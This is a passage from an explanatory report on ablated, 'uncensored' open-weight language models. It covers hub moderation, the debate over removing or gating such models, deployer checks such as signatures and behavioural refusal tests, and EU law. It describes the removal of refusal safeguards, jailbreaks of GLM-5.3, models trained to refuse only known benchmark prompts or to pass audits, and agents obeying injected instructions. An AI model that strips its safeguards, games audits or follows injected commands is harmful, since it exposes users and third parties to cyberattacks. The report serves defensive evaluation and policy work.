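Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face intervenes only after someone reports a model. A report opens a public discussion, according to the site's *Moderation* page. Of the models that Lin and colleagues classed as uncensored, 16.5% carried the site's "not for all audiences" mark. Many of the others may not have broken any rule, since the researchers' list includes official releases.

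*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer, reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as ablated for offensive cyber operations. The same publisher's other ablated GLM-5.3 stayed up, although users had to accept conditions to download it. The publisher claims this model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other publishers' models advertised for cyberattacks also stayed online, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one. If Hugging Face removed the model because of its marketing, a scan might have found the same missing refusals in both of the publisher's models, which would not explain why only one came down.

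GitHub, the main site for sharing code, addresses purpose more explicitly. Its malware rules take account of whether a project has a dual-use purpose. For some harmful uses of AI tools, such as making sexual images of people without their consent, it looks at how a project is configured, documented and marketed. A hub with a similar rule could treat a scan result as one piece of evidence among several.

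Hugging Face may also be changing owners. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), announced in September an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and support open-weight models from every developer. Stokel-Walker refers to the purchase in a November article but does not say whether the deal has closed.

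### Removing, labelling, gating or leaving models up

The ethicist Catherine Flick criticises the hosting of these models, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. She argues that the possible benefits of a model without safeguards don't outweigh the risks, and that nobody can control a model after its release. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Transformer that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering finished models to everyone goes further, and he called for conversations with Hugging Face about it. He also accepts that such models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

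The possible harm grows as open-weight models improve. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anthropic tested the newer GLM-5.3 in September 2026. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the model built complete exploits for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, succeeded in 56.

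Anthropic's tests also suggest that removing ablated copies would have a limited effect. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, so an attacker could use the official release instead. Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. An ablated copy is still more convenient. Stokel-Walker reports that in a separate set of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its restrictions. Vonk puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200, which a criminal group could easily afford but a casual user might not want to pay.

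Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a widely used ablation tool, defends these models. He told Transformer that ablation simply turns a model into "an answering machine", and 何 reports his claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The available data are not enough to tell whether he is right about demand. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use uncensored models, of which 37% were general chatbots and 16% were cybersecurity tools. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, but a count of applications would rarely include research on a model. In Lin and colleagues' sample, the metadata of 3,446 models mentioned sexual or other adult role-play, and the metadata of 413 mentioned offensive cybersecurity.

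Some research depends on access to uncensored models. Hurtado tested detectors on published ones, as did Huang and colleagues, and their work would be harder to repeat if a hub deleted all such models. There is also some evidence that these models are useful for defence, since Li, Qiu and colleagues could apply far more of the security patches written by an ablated Gemma than of those written by the original.

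Others argue for keeping powerful open-weight models available in general, which bears less directly on ablated ones. Z.ai says that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, according to Baptista and Chen. A Lawfare article calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to strengthen their defences. In October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That is weak evidence of safety, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

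Labelling would keep models available for research while warning other users. Lin and colleagues urge hubs to look for uncensored models themselves instead of waiting for complaints, and hubs could label the ones they find. But labels also make these models easier to find. The copying account that disappeared, for example, had chosen models by searching metadata for words associated with uncensored models. A hub could reduce this effect by removing labelled models from its search rankings. It would also need a way for publishers to contest a label, because at the measured error rates most labels based on a scan alone would be wrong.

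Gating, which makes users accept conditions or identify themselves before downloading, is a stricter compromise. Andrew Arditi, whose team identified the refusal direction, told Transformer that he feels torn and wants a middle course between models that developers fully control and models with almost every restriction removed. He has not endorsed gating specifically. There are precedents for it, since OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for finding security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

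A gate on one repository does little to restrict access if other accounts offer ungated copies. Hugging Face could extend the gate to quantised copies by comparing them with the gated original, but it does not control other sites. 10a Labs found that the documentation of 43% of the applications it identified mentions Ollama, a separate registry and program for running models locally. Only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

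## What deployers can check before using a derivative

A company that wants to build a derivative into a product has only one model to examine, so it can run slower tests than a hub can. It also faces different risks. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger describes an attacker who replaces a legitimate file with an altered one of the same name, either in a registry or during download. An insider could do the same to a model already in service. Labels can also be wrong without any attack, and a developer may deploy a base model or an ablated copy by mistake. The most common risk is probably a useful fine-tune that has accidentally lost some of its refusals. Cao and colleagues found this in more than half of the models they studied, all trained on harmless data.

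Some developers choose an uncensored model deliberately. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub repositories that use either Venice.ai's API or its uncensored Dolphin model. Developers who use a model through an API don't receive its weights, so they can test only its answers.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so a file whose hash matches the developer's is identical to the developer's file. But an attacker who can replace a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash listed beside it. Digital signatures address this because the publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

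*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing a whole model at once. The signature file lists the hash of every file in the release, and one signature covers the list. The list can include the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights. A valid signature shows that the expected publisher released these files and that nobody has changed them since. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

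A signature doesn't show what the publisher did to the model before signing it. Someone who ablates a model can sign the result, and the standard accepts self-signed certificates, so the deployer still has to decide whose key to trust. Similarly, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from cyber agencies in eight countries, notes that hashes and signatures verify training data only against its source. For models, it recommends validation at retrieval and continuous monitoring afterwards.

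Legitimate fine-tunes, quantised copies and format conversions all have different hashes from the original release, so a mismatch isn't evidence that someone tampered with refusal. A deployer who needs a quantised copy can download the signed original, convert it in-house and sign the result. A deployer using someone else's fine-tune has only the publisher's signature, which doesn't show whether the training left refusal intact.

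The smaller files deserve attention too. Fafuła compared the hashes of every weight file, configuration, tokenizer and chat template in two original releases and their ablated derivatives. Both derivatives came with a different chat template. The Qwen derivative's template was harmless because it formatted the study's prompts exactly as the original did. The Gemma derivative's template was out of date and garbled the system prompt, wrapping it in brackets and turning line breaks into visible code. Fafuła discarded all the results from that model and reran it with the original template. A deployer can catch this fault by formatting the same messages with both templates and comparing the tokens.

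### Comparing answers

A deployer can test whether a derivative still refuses by giving it and the original release the same harmful prompts, with the same system prompt and sampling settings, and judging every answer. The test should also include harmless prompts, because a damaged model may produce nonsense that some scoring schemes count as non-compliance, and a model that refuses ordinary questions is of little use.

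For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five originals on 50 prompts that DeepSeek R1 had drafted and Sokhansanj had revised. The modified models complied fully or partially with an average of 80.0% of the prompts, compared with 19.2% for the originals. The September 2025 preprint gave 74.1% and 18.8%. The figures of 74.1% and 19.2% that 10a Labs cites appear to combine the two versions.

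The averages don't show how much compliance varied between models and types of request. One original, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four complied with 18% or less. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, but compliance with requests for biased content rose least. Deployers should compare the original and the derivative in each category as well as overall.

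More recent tests of individual models have found larger gaps. Abliterlitics, for example, measured a rise from 30.8% to about 99% in one Gemma 4 E4B derivative. But some of the supposedly uncensored checkpoints that Hurtado processed still refused requests, so a deployer can't infer a model's behaviour from its label.

### Errors in behavioural tests

The easiest way to judge answers is to search them for refusal phrases. Messenger searched only the start of each reply, partly to avoid counting an "I won't" inside a message the model wrote for the user as a refusal. But this method would record a refusal when a model opens with "I can't recommend this" and then gives full instructions. It would also record a reply as compliance if the reply changed the subject without apologising.

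A language model can judge the whole answer, though some do this much better than others. Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand and compared five judges with those labels. On whether an answer complied, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with 68.3% of the labels, a distilled DeepSeek model with 89.0%, gpt-oss-120b with 94.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 97.3% and GPT-5 with 99.7%. These figures measure how well each judge matches one person's reading. The preprint used the distilled DeepSeek model and the published version used GPT-5, which may explain part of the rise from 74.1% to 80.0%, but the description of the prompts also changed.

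A simple formula shows how a judge's errors affect the comparison. Let c be the true compliance rate, s the share of compliant answers that the judge recognises, and f the share of other answers that it mistakes for compliance. Then

measured rate = cs + (1 − c)f

Suppose the original complies with 5% of prompts and the derivative with 25%, and the judge labels 90% of compliant answers (s = 0.9) and 10% of refusals (f = 0.1) as compliant. The measured rates are then 14% and 30%. The original looks nearly three times as compliant as it is, but the gap between the models only shrinks from 20 points to 16, because the judge's errors multiply it by s − f. This is another reason to compare the two models instead of using one model's score. The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models, which might not hold if fine-tuning has made the derivative begin every answer with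 a warning.

Small prompt sets also leave the compliance rate uncertain. If a model complies with none of 20 prompts, its true compliance rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it complies with none of 400, the upper limit is below 1%. A deployer who cares about one category, such as cybercrime, needs enough prompts from that category to estimate the compliance rate there.

Public benchmarks can make a derivative look safer or less safe than it is. Messenger warns that someone could train a model to refuse well-known test prompts while it still complies with new ones. Sokhansanj avoided those prompts because publishers may have used them to train models to stop refusing. A deployer can reduce both problems by writing some prompts for its own product and keeping them private.

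### Side effects of ablation

A deployer might want an ablated model because the original refuses legitimate work. Ablation is usually said to remove refusal and change nothing else. Fafuła tested this on a task with nothing to refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. All the models received the same analysts' briefs and debate transcripts, which Fafuła had saved in advance.

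The study compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with an ablated derivative of each from the same publisher. Each model made five predictions per stock per week for 60 stocks over 18 weeks, giving 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. Every answer also had to include a stated confidence between 0 and 1 and a sentence of self-criticism. The table shows how the ablated models differed from the originals.

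| Measure | Change in Gemma | Change in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that a stock would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words, per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words of self-criticism | +1.39 | +1.00 |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Share of decisions with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |

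Both ablated models were more optimistic, wrote longer self-criticism and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Stated confidence rose in one model and fell in the other. Qwen's time horizon changed, but Gemma's hardly did, because Gemma chose one week almost every time with or without ablation.

The optimism result is the strongest, because Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data. The rise in Polish stocks during the study can't explain the gap between the models, because they read the same evidence. The gap also persisted in weeks when the market fell (9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen). The result for uncertainty words is weaker, because Fafuła settled on the word list only after collecting data. Fafuła also predicted in advance that ablation would reduce the number of very low confidence scores, but that prediction failed because such scores hardly ever occurred.

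The study can't show that removing refusal in particular caused these shifts. It has no comparison edit of the same size in an unrelated direction, and the publisher's procedure isn't fully public. The study also covers only one task, in Polish. Still, a deployer receives the whole edit, whichever part of it caused the shifts.

These shifts matter most when the model acts as an agent and software carries out its decisions. Suppose a person reviews every decision with a stated confidence of 0.60 or less. In Fafuła's task, replacing the original Gemma with the ablated one would raise the share sent for review from 16% to 30%, even though the ablated Gemma was about as consistent as the original when it repeated a decision. With either Qwen model, the rule would send almost nothing for review. An operator who switches to an ablated model therefore needs to reset any threshold based on stated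 confidence and check whether that confidence predicts mistakes at all.

Ablation can make a model better at some tasks and worse at others. Li and colleagues found that the original Gemma was better at several simpler tasks, such as detecting and classifying vulnerabilities, when the prompt used neutral wording. Adding security terms or a statement of authorisation to the prompt could shrink or reverse that lead. The ablated Gemma was better at repairing code, and 32.8% of its patches compiled, compared with 9.0% for the original. In the Qwen pair, the ablated model's first choice of vulnerable line was correct 6.95% of the time, compared with 4.10% for the original. An operator should therefore test both models on the tasks and prompts it will use.

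Neither study gave the models tools. An agent that can send emails or run commands may come across a harmful instruction in a web page or document, and an ablated model is probably less likely to refuse it. An operator using an ablated model can't rely on refusal as a safeguard and has to limit what the agent can do.

### An intake sequence

A deployer can run these checks in order, starting with the one that takes the least effort. Suppose a retailer wants a customer-service chatbot and finds a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. According to its model card, the publisher trained it on 20,000 support conversations. The retailer's results below are invented.

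1. **Integrity.** The files match the publisher's signed list. The chat template differs from Meta's, but both produce the same tokens from the retailer's test messages. The retailer can rule out a substitution since publication, so it records the hashes and continues. If the signature had failed, it would have discarded the files.

2. **Lineage.** The derivative's weights differ by 2% from the instruction-tuned release and by more from the base model. This supports the parent named on the card, so the retailer uses the instruction-tuned release as its reference. If the base model had been closer, the derivative might never have had Meta's safety training, and the retailer would have gone straight to the behavioural test.

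3. **Weight difference.** In an average matrix, the leading direction holds 30% of the squared change, which is plausible for a merged adapter. The attention and MLP matrices don't share a direction, and none of the leading directions matches the refusal direction. The retailer finds no sign of ablation, but training could still have weakened refusal. A shared direction that matched the refusal direction would have pointed to a deliberate edit. Because the card mentions no such edit, the retailer would then have had good reason to reject the model.

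4. **Activation scan.** At the end of the chat template, the derivative keeps 45% of the original's separation along the refusal direction. That is close to the median for models with weakened refusal in Cao and colleagues' study, but some of their Gemma fine-tunes kept about as much with little rise in compliance. A result of 45% is therefore a reason for a thorough behavioural test, but not for rejection. A higher figure wouldn't have let the retailer skip that test, because activation scans can miss models that comply with almost everything.

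5. **Behavioural test.** The retailer gives both models 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. The original complies with 12 of the harmful ones (3%) and the derivative with 92 (23%). Both answer nearly all the harmless ones. The retailer concludes that the fine-tune has lost some of its refusals and decides not to use it alone in a public chatbot.

To see how certain the last result is, the retailer can calculate a standard error for the difference between the two rates:

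√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the compliance rates and n is the number of prompts. With rates of 0.03 and 0.23 and 400 prompts, the standard error is 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 16 to 24 points for the gap. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. Messenger needed two to three minutes per model for 20 prompts on a data-centre GPU. At that speed, 800 prompts on each of two models would take at most about four hours.

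The retailer could choose another fine-tune, or it could add a filter for requests and answers and then test the whole system. It could also train the model further on examples of refusal and repeat the last three steps. For an internal tool that only sorts support tickets, it might accept the model as it is. If the publisher releases an update, the old results no longer apply and the retailer starts the sequence again.

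A deployer who only wants to know whether a model complies with harmful requests could skip to the fifth step, the behavioural test, which would have caught the model that Hurtado built to pass the combined audit. But this test can miss a backdoor if none of its prompts contain the trigger. It also can't distinguish a model with its original safety training from an ablated one that someone has retrained to refuse, and further training may remove restored refusals more easily than original ones.

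### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that covers most large language models. Someone who modifies such a model can become a provider too, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original took and can't estimate it, the law firm Freshfields says the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for others.

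Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below either figure. If the 20,000 support conversations in the example averaged 500 tokens, they would total 10 million tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training an 8-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. The lower threshold is roughly 70,000 times that. Ablation needs even less computation because it involves no training.

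The threshold may not be decisive. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes it as a rule of thumb. The main test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Someone could argue that removing refusal from a highly capable model changes its systemic risk, even if the removal takes very little computation. The Commission says its guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

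A modifier who does become a provider has to document only the modification, including any new training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers must also carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

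A company that uses a derivative without modifying it has different obligations, which depend on what the system does. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent site about the Act, gives the delay as 16 months for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and 12 months for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The rules now apply from December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The Act's transparency duties weren't part of that delay and have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

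Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that the amending law also added two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026. They concern AI-generated sexual deepfakes made without consent and child sexual abuse material, according to MLex's *EU legislative package to simplify AI rules to come into force* (2026). A deployer whose derivative can produce images should therefore include these categories when testing whether safeguards still work, using methods that don't generate illegal material.

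Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, advises government bodies to evaluate "open source" AI differently from other open-source software, because a developer can release a model under an open licence without publishing its training data.
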